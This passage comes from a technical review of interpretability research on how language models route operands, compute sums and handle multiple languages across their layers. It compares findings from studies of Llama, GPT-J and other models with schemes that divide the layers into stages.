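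The results still disagree after the layer numbering is fixed. If L15H13 fetches the second number in the sixteenth layer and L16H21 fetches the first in the seventeenth, the last token should hold only one of the numbers between those layers. Overwriting either the last token or the other tokens at that point should mix numbers from the two prompts and produce neither sum. But Yan's table gives a success rate of about 99% for overwriting the other tokens across the range of layers up to 16. The rate may be lower at the last layer of that range, or the last token may read the second number again in the seventeenth layer.

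The two studies also seem to disagree about the BOS token. Mamidanna and colleagues found that blocking attention to it severely hurt performance, but Yan removed all attention after the switch, including attention to BOS, with almost no loss. The interventions differ, however. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so blocking BOS forces a head that was attending mostly to it to read from other tokens and write the result into the residual stream. Zeroing a head's output removes its contribution entirely. Attention to BOS may also matter mainly in the layers before the switch, which Yan's experiment left intact.

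With every count starting at 1, the results for operand routing line up as follows:

| Model | Experiment | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Swapping attention outputs | 12–19 | 0.27–0.43 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Waiting, then restricted attention | 10–16 | 0.31–0.50 |
| GPT-J | Swapping attention outputs | 11–18 | 0.39–0.64 |
| GPT-J | Patching single heads | Mostly 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
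| GPT-J | Waiting, then restricted attention | 10–17 | 0.36–0.61 |
| Llama 3 8B | Waiting, then restricted attention | 16–17 | 0.50–0.53 |
| Llama 3 8B | Overwriting the residual stream | Complete by 17 | 0.53 |

### Routing against the stage schemes

The order of the steps fits the four-stage scheme. The model builds features at the numbers' own tokens, moves them, and then forms a prediction at the last token. As with facts, most of this order is unavoidable, so the long delay before routing is more informative. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in the first layer's MLP that already respond to numerical properties, such as being greater than 100 or ending in 8. In Llama, the numbers don't reach the last token until about 15 layers later, and nothing in the arithmetic requires such a delay. This could reflect a general schedule that reserves the middle layers for this kind of transfer.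 It could also mean that the model needs those layers to identify the task at the last token, which would fit the early arrival of the operator.

Llama routes operands to the last token almost exactly at the midpoint of its depth, where movement between tokens fits best in the four-stage scheme, and the ranges for Pythia and GPT-J include that depth. GPT-NeoX-20B matches less well, since its range is centred at 0.35, slightly outside the margin of 0.1. In Agarwal's copying experiment on facts, the answer reached the last token of Llama 3 8B at a depth of about 0.65, somewhat later than the switch Yan found for sums.

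The three-phase scheme fits less well on depth, as it did for facts, because in all four models the numbers move during the compression phase. Its claim that most heads are idle in the middle layers does fit Llama, where 59 of the 64 heads in the two layers that move the numbers could be removed with little effect on performance. The scheme allows for a few active heads on specific prompts, which could explain the other five. But Llama doesn't need the selective late attention of the refinement phase for this task, since Yan removed attention from the last 15 layers with almost no effect on performance.

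Attention moves the operands to the last token, in the layers where the 2024 version of Lad and colleagues' scheme places a shift from attention to MLPs. In Llama, the burst of attention comes right at this shift, and in GPT-J it continues past it, to a relative depth of about 0.6. MLPs then do most of the computation at the last token, and this order of attention followed by MLPs matches the scheme. The first half of the layers does not match, because Llama can add three numbers without any of them influencing another token before the sixteenth layer, while the scheme has attention most active in that half.

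## Arithmetic: how later layers compute the result

Yan found that attention does little in Llama 3 8B once both numbers have reached the last token, so the MLPs in the remaining layers have to compute the answer from them. Studies of several models suggest that many neurons each narrow the answer down a little, and that the right number gets the highest logit because it is consistent with most of these constraints.

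### Neurons that act as partial rules

Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the depth at which Llama 3 8B's vectors contain the answer. For each layer and token, they trained a linear probe to pick the right answer out of 1,000 numbers. Only the probes at the last token became accurate, starting at layer 16 (counting from 0), a relative depth of 0.53. The corresponding depths were 0.50 in Llama 3 70B, 0.47 in Pythia 6.9B and 0.64 in GPT-J.

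They then patched the MLP neurons at the last token one by one, and few had much effect. The model still answered correctly when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of layers 16 to 31, about 1.5% of each layer, and set the rest to their averages. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were specific to that operation.

An MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to its input. For the prompt "226 − 68 =", one neuron in layer 24 fires because the result lies between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds raises the logits of numbers in that range. Each such neuron amounts to a partial rule about the answer, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic.

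A few rules that each fit many numbers can together narrow the result to one. Suppose three neurons fire for 226 − 68: one for results between 150 and 180, one for results that end in 8, and one for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also fits the third. Each neuron raises the logits of all the numbers that fit its rule, so 158 gets three contributions and every other number gets fewer.

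Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a rule of this kind. Setting all the neurons of one rule type to zero cut accuracy by 29 points, from an average of 95%, on prompts where the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer. The prompts Llama got wrong had more matching neurons than the prompts it got right, so missing rules did not cause its mistakes. But the matching neurons gave the right answer a slightly smaller total boost on the prompts it got wrong.

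Some rule neurons respond to only one of the numbers, for example when it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and often add features for later layers to use instead of promoting answers. Nikankin and colleagues show four example neurons for addition. The two in layers 16 and 17 respond to the operands, and the two in layer 31 respond to the result. Four neurons are too few to establish that operands are processed before the result, but GPT-J provides better evidence for this order.

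### Building the sum before writing it out

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number *a* with a linear part and several circular parts:

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The linear part gives the size of the number. The circle with period *T* = 10 gives its last digit, because 6, 16 and 26 all fall at the same point on it. Together the parts form a kind of helix.

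Eleven MLPs at the last token, all in layers 14–27 (counting from 0), account for 95% of the effect of patching all 28. Those in layers 14–18, at relative depths of 0.54 to 0.68, read the helices of the two operands and build a helix for their sum. They affect the answer mostly through later layers. From layer 19 (0.71), the MLPs read the helix of the sum and write more directly to the logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the earlier MLPs use identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*, but they could not isolate this step.

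There is a mathematical reason for having at least two steps. Just after attention has delivered the operands, a simple neuron's input is a sum of one term that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*, say *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*). For any such neuron,

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

A neuron whose input is the sum of a separate contribution from each operand gets the same total input from 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 as it does from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron fires when its input is positive, and it fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, that total is positive, so it must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. It therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" until an earlier MLP has combined the operands. This limit doesn't apply directly to Llama's gated MLPs, whose neurons multiply two such inputs.

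The helix and the partial rules are probably two descriptions of much the same neurons. A neuron whose response to the sum has a period of 10 fires for every result with a particular last digit, which is also a rule. However, the helix of the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because of Llama's gated MLPs.

### Separate neurons for units, tens and hundreds

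Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that Llama 3 treats the digits of a number separately, even though it writes a number like 578 as a single token. They grouped sums by the digits added in one column, such as all sums with 7 + 1 in the units, and looked for neurons whose activations were similar within a group but different between groups. This gave one set of neurons for each digit position, with little overlap between the sets.

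To test the sets of neurons, they gave the model 347 + 231 (= 578) and replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 261 + 512 (= 773). If these neurons control only the last digit, the answer should become 573. In Llama 3 8B, they swapped activations from the layer where the changed operand arrives, 15 or 16, up to layer 24 (counting from 0). Extending the swap to layer 28 made little difference. The table shows how often these swaps produced exactly the intended answer when the second number in the addition differed.

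| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

These rates come from the best of several cut-offs for membership in each set, so they are somewhat inflated. The sets are also large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a Llama 3 8B layer belonged to one of them, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found 1.5% sufficient. The stronger evidence is that when a swap changed the answer, it usually changed only the targeted digit.

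Carries would break this independence, so Baeumel and colleagues left them out of the main experiments and tested them separately. In 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units neurons with those from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 carries a 1. The model's answer shifted mainly towards 572, not 582, so the units neurons changed the units digit without adding the carry to the tens. Some other mechanism probably handles carries.

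Baeumel and colleagues also looked at the strongest neurons in each set and found partial rules among them. The hundreds set included a neuron for results from 900 to 999, and the units set included one for even results. The check was small and informal, but it suggests that at least some of the rules belong to a calculation organised by digit.

### Rough size and last digit in parallel

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of units that are easier to interpret than neurons, and mapped how those units influence one another on this prompt. The calculation followed two main paths at once. One combined a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to give a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92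 that ends in 5 is 95. The model combined the two results late, and almost no unit represented the complete answer before the last layers.

The researchers tested this map by suppressing units in the model itself. Suppressing the units for "ends in 6" left the rough path mostly intact, and the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the units for "ends in 9" produced 91 rather than the 92 expected from 6 + 6, so the map is incomplete.

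Yan's measurements in Llama 3 8B also suggest that the model represents digits separately at first and combines them later. For each possible sum of the two units digits, from 0 to 18, Yan found the direction that marks it in the last token's vector, and repeated this for different tens digits. At layer 17 in Yan's numbering, the directions for the same units sum were nearly identical across tens digits, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. By layer 28, the similarity had fallen to 0.41. The later layers' representation of the units therefore depends on the tens, which makes sense if these layers help raise the probability of whole numbers such as 578.

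### One sum from start to finish

These results give the following timeline at the last token for 347 + 231 in Llama 3 8B. The timeline combines studies that used slightly different prompts.

| Layers, counted from 0 | Relative depth | What happens at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Up to 0.47 | The operands have not arrived |
| 15–16 | 0.50–0.53 | Attention brings in 231, then 347 |
| 16–24 | 0.53–0.78 | MLP neurons work on 7 + 1, 4 + 3 and 3 + 2 |
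| About 24 | 0.78 | The logit lens begins to rank 578 among its top three tokens |
| 25–31 | 0.81–1.00 | Rule neurons continue to promote numbers that fit |

The logit-lens figure comes from Mamidanna and colleagues, who found that the right answer clearly emerges around layer 24. This is also where the swaps of digit neurons stop gaining from extra layers. Nikankin and colleagues' probes read the answer eight layers earlier, but a probe may do some of the addition itself. If the vector contains *a* and *b* in linear form, a linear probe can score each candidate answer *s* by

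$$s(a+b) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2$$

This score is highest at *s* = *a* + *b*, even if the model has not yet added the numbers. The same method fails for products, which the probes also covered, so it can't be the whole explanation. But it is a reason to treat layer 16 as the earliest point where the model could have the sum, and layer 24 as the point by which it has usually put the sum into a form the output matrix can read.

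In GPT-NeoX-20B, the 44-layer model in which Baeumel and colleagues swapped attention outputs, a rough answer appeared before the exact one. On subtractions of large numbers, the error of the logit lens's top prediction fell markedly at layers 23 and 26 (counting from 1; relative depths 0.52 and 0.59). The top predictions were reliably numbers from layer 29 onwards.

### When the answer takes several tokens

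Gemma and Qwen models split numbers into digits. For 347 + 285, they have to write the 6 of 632 first, then the 3, then the 2, with a separate pass through all the layers for each digit. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes each digit in terms of two quantities, the sum *r* of the digits in its column and the carry *c* from the column to its right. The digit is then

$$s = (r + c) \bmod 10$$

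In the example, the hundreds column gives 3 + 2 = 5, and the first digit is 6 only because the tens column carries. The model has to work out that carry before it writes the tens and units digits.

Baeumel and colleagues examined the first of these passes in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. Information about the operands reached the last token at layer 28, a relative depth of about 0.7, compared with 0.5 in Llama 3 8B. From layer 28 to the final layer, neurons for the hundreds digit made up 70–90% of each MLP. The set of neurons for the tens digit was large only in layers 28 to 31, where it may have determined whether there was a carry. They found no set for the units digit, which doesn't matter yet because the model can compute it on a later pass.

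The later arrival may be due to Gemma having to assemble each number from its digits, which Llama's tokenizer makes unnecessary, though the two models also differ in other ways. The passes for the second and third digits could have different layouts again, because the model can read the digits it has already written. Yan also warns that attention may become necessary again when an answer has several tokens. A depth measured for one-token answers therefore doesn't carry over to these models, or from the first digit of an answer to the next.

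### Resemblance to prediction ensembling

The steps follow the order of the four-stage scheme, with features of the operands computed first, then features of the result, then the answer. Much of this order is unavoidable, at least in models with simple MLPs, because the computation needs at least two steps. A mild exception is that in GPT-NeoX-20B, numbers became more probable as the next token at around layer 9, before the operands arrived. The right type of answer thus became more probable before the model could compute a particular one, as also happens when models recall facts.

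Most of the calculation takes place between depths 0.5 and 0.9, which fits prediction ensembling fairly well. In GPT-J, however, the MLPs at 0.54 to 0.68 are still building the sum. That function belongs to feature engineering, which the scheme ends at about 0.5, so part of this work falls outside even the 0.1 margin. Nearly all of the calculation also falls within the three-phase scheme's compression phase, but that match is weak evidence because the phase is so long.

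The component matches both schemes better for arithmetic than for factual recall. MLPs perform nearly all of the computation, while most attention heads contribute almost nothing. In GPT-J, though, a few late heads also write the answer to the logits.

Many neurons make small contributions to the logits in arithmetic, as the prediction neurons of Lad and colleagues do, but this alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the final logits are a sum of contributions on any task. The two mechanisms differ in what the neurons contribute. In an ensemble, many neurons promote the same token, and removing some of them mainly makes the prediction less confident. Rule neurons supply different constraints, and the answer is the number that satisfies them all. Disturbing one constraint can therefore produce a specific wrong answer, such as 573 in Llama or 98 in Haiku. The two overlap somewhat,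 because several rules often support the same answer and accuracy partly survives the loss of one.

In roughly the last quarter of the layers, arithmetic probably shares a mechanism with the universal stages of inference, where neurons promote sets of numbers directly, much as prediction neurons promote sets of words. Between 50% and about 70% of the way through the layers, the two are similar mostly in where they occur. The neurons there compute properties of the sum, which the model does not represent anywhere until information about both operands reaches the last token.

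## Multilingual processing: shared middle layers and language-specific ends

Researchers who study how language models translate often divide the layers into three groups. The first layers process the words of the input language, the middle layers handle their meaning in a form that many languages share, and the last layers turn the result into words of the output language. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) reports that neurons specific to a single language lie mostly in the first and last layers, and that switching off those for Chinese can make a model respond in English.

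This three-part picture also divides the layers into stages, based on whether processing is language-specific or shared. The first and last stages lie in roughly the same layers as detokenization and residual sharpening. The multilingual evidence could therefore support the four-stage scheme, or it could reflect different processing in the same layers.

### English words in the middle of Llama 2

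*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applies the logit lens to the three sizes of Llama 2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers. English makes up 89.7% of the models' training text. Chinese makes up only 0.13%, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens.

Many of the tokens the lens returns don't reveal their language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German. Wendler and colleagues therefore used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. Their translation prompts list four words in another language, such as French, with their Chinese translations, and then a fifth word, such as "fleur". The prompt ends with the opening quotation mark of the answer, so the next token should be 花, Chinese for "flower". Other prompts ask the model to repeat a Chinese word or to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

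At the last token, the researchers recorded the probabilities of the Chinese word 花 and the English word "flower" after every layer. On translation and gap-filling, all three models showed the same pattern. In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability, and the distribution was nearly uniform, with an entropy of about 14 bits (the maximum for 32,000 tokens is about 15). Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply. The probability of the Chinese word grew slowly, overtook that of the English word and jumped in the last few layers. In the 80-layer model, counting from 1, English dominated in layers 41–70 and Chinese in layers 71–80.

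It is tempting to conclude that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion, because most of the middle-layer vector has little to do with any word. They measure this with token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t\,\cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t}\,\cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here *h* is the vector at the last token and *u* is a token's row in the output matrix. If *h* were a typical token's own row, the score would be about 1. In the largest model, the score stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as Chinese tokens became more probable than English ones. Even when "flower" was the top token, most of *h* lay in directions that have little effect on the output, where the model could store the context or the target language.

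Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because so much of the training data was English. The logit lens would exaggerate such a bias because probabilities grow exponentially with logits. If the concept's vector gave "flower" a logit only 3 points higher than it gave 花, the probability of "flower" would be about 20 times as high, so the lens could show mostly English even if the vector matched both words quite well.

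Results from the repetition prompts also suggest that the tokenizer matters. In Chinese, the correct word and its English counterpart rose in probability together, but in German, French and Russian the English word rose first. Every Chinese word in the experiment was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suspect that the detour through English is less pronounced when a language has its own tokens.

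### Changing the language and the concept separately

The logit lens can't show whether the model uses concept and language as separate pieces of information. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues tested this in Llama 2 7B with activation patching (*Separating Tongue from Thought*, 2024). In one pair of prompts, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". For 200 such pairs, they copied the vector at the last token from the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time.

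| Layer of the copied vector, counted from 0 | Relative depth | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | 0.03–0.38 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | 0.41–0.53 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | 0.56–1.00 | "Book" in Italian |

Between layers 12 and 16, the vector at the last token determines the output language but does not yet contain the concept, which is added from about layer 16 to layer 20. The type of answer is therefore determined before the specific answer, as it is in English prompts about facts. However, Dumas and colleagues note that a parallel study of multilingual factual recall found the opposite order, with the concept before the language.

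To change the concept and keep the language, they patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing the vector for "lemon" with the vector for "book" from a given layer onward. When the replacement began anywhere from layer 0 to layer 15, the model answered "book" in Chinese. Starting later did not work, because the vector at the prompt's last token already contained the original concept.

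These results still allow two explanations. The model might store "book" in the same form whatever the input language, or it might store a separate German "book" and French "book" and have a translation circuit for each pair of languages. Dumas and colleagues separated the two by averaging the vectors for one concept over five input languages. If each vector is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part, the average over *k* languages is

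$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_i\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

Averaging representations across *k* languages fully preserves the concept part they share. If the language-specific parts are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average has only 1/*k* of the original squared length, so averaging five languages makes the concept stand out. If each language instead had its own version of the concept, the average would be a mixture unlike the input any translation circuit normally receives, and performance should fall.

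Patching in the average raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages did not, so the gain seems to come from mixing languages. The average also improved translation in Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. However, the experiment used simple concepts and did not include words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which have no direct counterpart in most languages.

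Dumas and colleagues' result gives stronger evidence for shared middle layers than the logit lens does, because the model has to use the averaged vector to answer. It does not settle whether the shared representation is English, since an English-like component common to all five languages would also remain after averaging.

### Whether the shared middle needs English

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* that models convert a question into English, solve it in English and convert the answer back. They also propose that, in the solving step, attention carries out the reasoning in English while MLPs supply knowledge from several languages. They gave non-English questions to two 32-layer models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, and decoded the models' vectors into tokens. Most tokens were non-English in the early layers, English in the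 middle layers and non-English again in the final layers.

To test the proposal, they looked for neurons that matter for a particular language, defining a neuron as a row or column of a weight matrix in either attention or an MLP. They measured a neuron's importance by how far a layer's output moves when the neuron's weights are set to zero, and counted the neuron as specific to a language if its importance passed a threshold on every text in that language. Deactivating these neurons, about 0.13% of the total, cut Vicuna's average summarisation score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37. Deactivating the same number of random neurons changed almost nothing.

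The next table shows Vicuna's percentage accuracy on reading-comprehension questions with such neurons deactivated in one part of the stack. The last column averages German, Chinese and Spanish.

| Where the neurons were deactivated (layers from 1) | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 57.5 | 53.9 |
| Layers 1–8 | 56.5 | 46.0 |
| Layers 9–30 | 40.9 | 38.6 |
| Layers 31–32 | 57.9 | 52.8 |

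The early layers clearly contain something the model needs for other languages but not for English. Zhao and colleagues take the middle row as evidence that the model relies on English there, because performance drops as much in English as in the other languages. But their definition doesn't require a neuron to be unimportant for other languages, so these neurons may serve all of them. For example, deactivating the middle-layer neurons selected on Spanish text cut accuracy to 28.6% in Spanish and 29.5% in English. This supports shared processing in the middle layers but gives little evidence about whether that processing is in English.

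Zhao and colleagues' evidence for the last part is weaker. Deactivating the language neurons in the final layers lowered summarisation scores outside English by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. The boundaries between the parts are also approximate. They tried 4, 6 or 8 layers at the start and 2, 3 or 4 at the end, keeping the numbers for which deactivation hurt performance in Chinese most while sparing English. For Vicuna's early part the best choice was 8, the largest they tried, so the true boundary may be deeper.

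Zhao and colleagues also examined Chinese Llama, a model with extra training on Chinese text, and found that Chinese dominated its middle layers whatever the input language. A model's working language, if it has one, therefore seems to depend on its training data.

A 2025 study by Schut, Gal and Farquhar is another source for the claim that models work in English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, summarise its finding as a systematic bias towards English-like representations, whatever the input language. Their own experiments suggest that the shared middle layers can form without any English. They trained small 12-layer GPT-2-style models on mixtures of English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text, and another model on equal parts of the other four languages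 and no English.

They then trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of MLP substitute that Anthropic's researchers used to trace addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each unit, or feature, they calculated the share of its activations that came from each language, then the entropy of those shares, scaled to a maximum of 1. A feature active only in German scores 0, one equally active in two languages scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking at layers 5–6 (counting from 0; relative depths 0.50 to 0.58).

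Harrasse and colleagues' 4-layer models had similar scores at every layer, so their conclusion that a shared middle is a property of the architecture is too strong. A model apparently needs enough layers for the pattern to appear, although the small models were also trained on different text (simple children's stories). The shared middle doesn't depend on English, but more English in the training data draws it closer to English. As English's share of the data grew, the overlap between other languages' features and English features rose from 77% to 84%.

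The middle layers of some larger models seem to favour English less. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, gave Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models multiple-choice questions in many languages. At every fourth layer, they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, the English answers were more probable. In Gemma 2 27B, the answers in the question's language were more probable from layer 22 of 46 onwards, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 32B also tended to favour them.

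Lim and colleagues attribute the difference to size, but size can't be the whole explanation. Qwen 2.5 7B behaved like the larger models even though it is smaller than Gemma 2 9B, and Llama 2 70B, the largest of these models, went through English on Wendler and colleagues' prompts. The mix of languages in training may matter more. The tasks also differ, since a multiple-choice question already contains the possible answers in its own language.

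The language of the middle layers seems to affect performance. Lim and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's vectors for English questions and for the same questions in another language. Adding this difference to the last token's vector made the answers more like the English ones and improved accuracy in the smaller models, while subtracting it lowered accuracy. The gain doesn't prove that the model reasons in English, because the model also answers English questions better, so the difference may include more than language.

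### Language information at every layer

A model with shared middle layers could discard the input language there or keep it alongside the concept. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) conclude that these features are represented "everywhere". They studied Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers (counting from 1), and represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors.

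In the study's largest test, researchers trained a classifier at each layer to identify the language of a sentence, using about a million sentences in some 200 languages. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same 400,000 sentences also formed separate clusters at every layer. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98–99% of the sentences lay closest to the centre of their own language's cluster, although the clusters overlapped somewhat more at layer 8 than at 16.

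Martins and Dunn also used 70 sentences that could be either Spanish or Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". Putting a clearly French, Spanish or Portuguese sentence in front shifted the ambiguous sentence's vector, but less in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. They take this as a sign that the outer layers hold more language information. They explain the earlier reports as a difference of degree, in which every layer represents the language but some more strongly than others.

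Their results are evidence against language-free middle layers, but they are compatible with concepts shared across languages. If a vector is the sum of a concept part and a language part, as Dumas and colleagues suppose, a classifier can detect the language at any depth. This is likely because the residual stream carries forward what the first layers add about the language. The clusters don't show that language outweighs content either. The three centres average over the same sentences, so they differ only in language, and comparing distances to them would sort sentences by language even if language made up a small part of each vector. The results also come from one small model and from averages over whole sentences, so they are weak evidence about the last token, where the model forms its answer.

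To learn which layers use the language information, researchers have to remove it and see what changes. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. For each language, they collected the features that were active in all of 100 sentences, then discarded those also active in all of 100 sequences of random tokens, to filter out features that respond to punctuation or to text in general. Fewer than five features per language remained at the layer they examined most closely, about 90% of the way through the model.

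These features were most numerous in the earliest and latest layers, as the three-part picture predicts, but those in late layers were much more strongly active. Wong and colleagues then removed the two strongest features for a language at each layer, which made the model worse at predicting text in that language but had almost no effect on other languages. The damage was generally larger in later layers. They cite a 2025 study in which Chou and colleagues reliably switched the output language by changing a small number of such features in the middle-to-late layers.

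The early and late layers therefore differ in how much the output depends on a few language features. However, early features may matter more than the ablations suggest, because later layers can recover the language from other features or earlier tokens. Removing the English features had almost no effect at most layers. Wong and colleagues suggest that English information is spread over many general features, which is consistent with shared middle layers that lean towards English.

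### Conceptualization, reasoning and textualization

*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* extends the three-part division of layers to tasks in general. In this scheme, conceptualization layers turn the prompt into abstract representations, reasoning layers compute the answer, and textualization layers put it into words. The reasoning layers include an active section and, in some cases, an idle one that adds little.

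The study uses last-token vectors from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, on three logic datasets and one dataset of school maths problems. Vectors for the same question in two languages become more similar in the early layers, stay similar through the middle layers and separate at the end. Vectors for two different questions in the same language do roughly the opposite. So in the middle layers, the last token's vector depends more on the question than on its language, which Martins and Dunn's sentence averages could not show.

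The exact boundaries are harder to defend. For Llama 3 8B, the similarity between the English and Chinese versions of one set of logic questions is 0.58 at layer 0, 0.64 at layer 1, 0.75 at layer 2 and 0.77 at layer 3. The scheme puts the first boundary at layer 2 because the rise first slows there. But the similarity keeps rising to 0.85 at layer 12, so the two languages are still converging well inside the "reasoning" layers. Textualization, when the model starts putting the answer into words, begins at layer 30 under a separate rule based on how much neighbouring layers differ. But the similarity has already fallen from 0.81 at layer 23 to 0.63 at layer 29, so the languages separate several layers before that boundary.

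The study then uses the scheme to choose which layers to fine-tune (train further on a task). It reduces the numerical precision of one block at a time, or of all blocks but one, and picks the block that seems to matter most. The table gives Llama 3 8B's accuracy, in percent, after training different blocks on one logic dataset (ProofWriter) and on the maths problems (GSM8K).

| Block trained | Layers in the block | ProofWriter | GSM8K |
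|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Conceptualization | 2 | 37.3 | 74.0 |
| Active reasoning | 18 (ProofWriter), 20 (GSM8K) | 57.7 | 67.9 |
| Idle reasoning | 10 (ProofWriter), 8 (GSM8K) | 48.1 | 65.2 |
| Textualization | 2 | 46.4 | 56.5 |
| All | 32 | 56.1 | 67.8 |

On the logic datasets, training the active reasoning layers gave the best result of any block in both models. However, those blocks have 18 to 23 layers and the blocks at the ends have two or three, so the larger blocks may do better because they have more weights to adjust. Comparing blocks of equal size would test this.

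The maths result is more informative because training two layers beat training all 32, which the number of weights can't explain. But it isn't clear that conceptualization was the bottleneck. In the precision test, lowering the precision of the active reasoning layers reduced accuracy on these problems slightly more (to 58.95%) than lowering that of the conceptualization layers (to 60.30%), and both figures varied by about 2 points between runs. In Qwen2, training any of the blocks or the whole model lowered accuracy on the same problems from its starting value of 78.85%.

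The tuning results therefore show that the best layers to train depend on the task and the model. They don't show that the first layers conceptualize or that the middle layers reason, because the accuracies don't depend on how the blocks are labeled.

### The two ends and the four-stage scheme

The next table gives the relative depths at which the shared middle layers begin and end, according to Wendler and colleagues for Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues for Vicuna and Mistral, and *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning* for the other two models.

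| Model | Method | Middle begins after | Middle ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Logit lens | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Vicuna 7B | Deactivating neurons | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | Deactivating neurons | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3 8B | Similarity of vectors | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2 7B | Similarity of vectors | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Estimates of where the shared middle layers end fall within a narrow range, but estimates of where they begin vary from 0.06 to 0.50. Most of that variation probably comes from differences in method. The logit lens can't detect a concept until its representation resembles a word's, whereas two vectors can become similar long before that.

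The order of the steps fits the four-stage scheme, but the task requires much of that order, as it does for factual recall and addition. Llama 2 determined the output language before it assembled the concept at the last token. The reverse order was also possible, and the scheme doesn't predict which comes first.

The late steps match the scheme well in depth. At the last token of Llama 2 70B, the English word gains probability between 0.5 and 0.88 of the way through the layers, almost exactly where the scheme puts prediction ensembling, and the Chinese word overtakes it in the range of residual sharpening. In Llama 2 7B, the concept reaches the last token at 0.53 to 0.66, which is close enough to the midpoint for a step that moves information between tokens. This movement falls within the compression phase of the three-phase scheme, as it did for facts and sums. But the refinement phase,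 in which vectors gain token-specific detail from 0.85 onwards, fits the change from a concept to a particular word fairly well.

There is little evidence on the separate roles of attention and MLPs. Dumas and colleagues patched whole vectors, which combine the outputs of both. Harrasse and colleagues found that late features standing in for MLPs influence the output language, which fits a scheme that assigns the later stages to MLPs. When they replaced one language's late features with another's, the second language's word rose sharply in the ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further adjustments. In Zhao and colleagues' models, attention mattered more than MLPs throughout the middle part, but that part covers about 70% of the layers, too many to test where one component becomes more important than the other.

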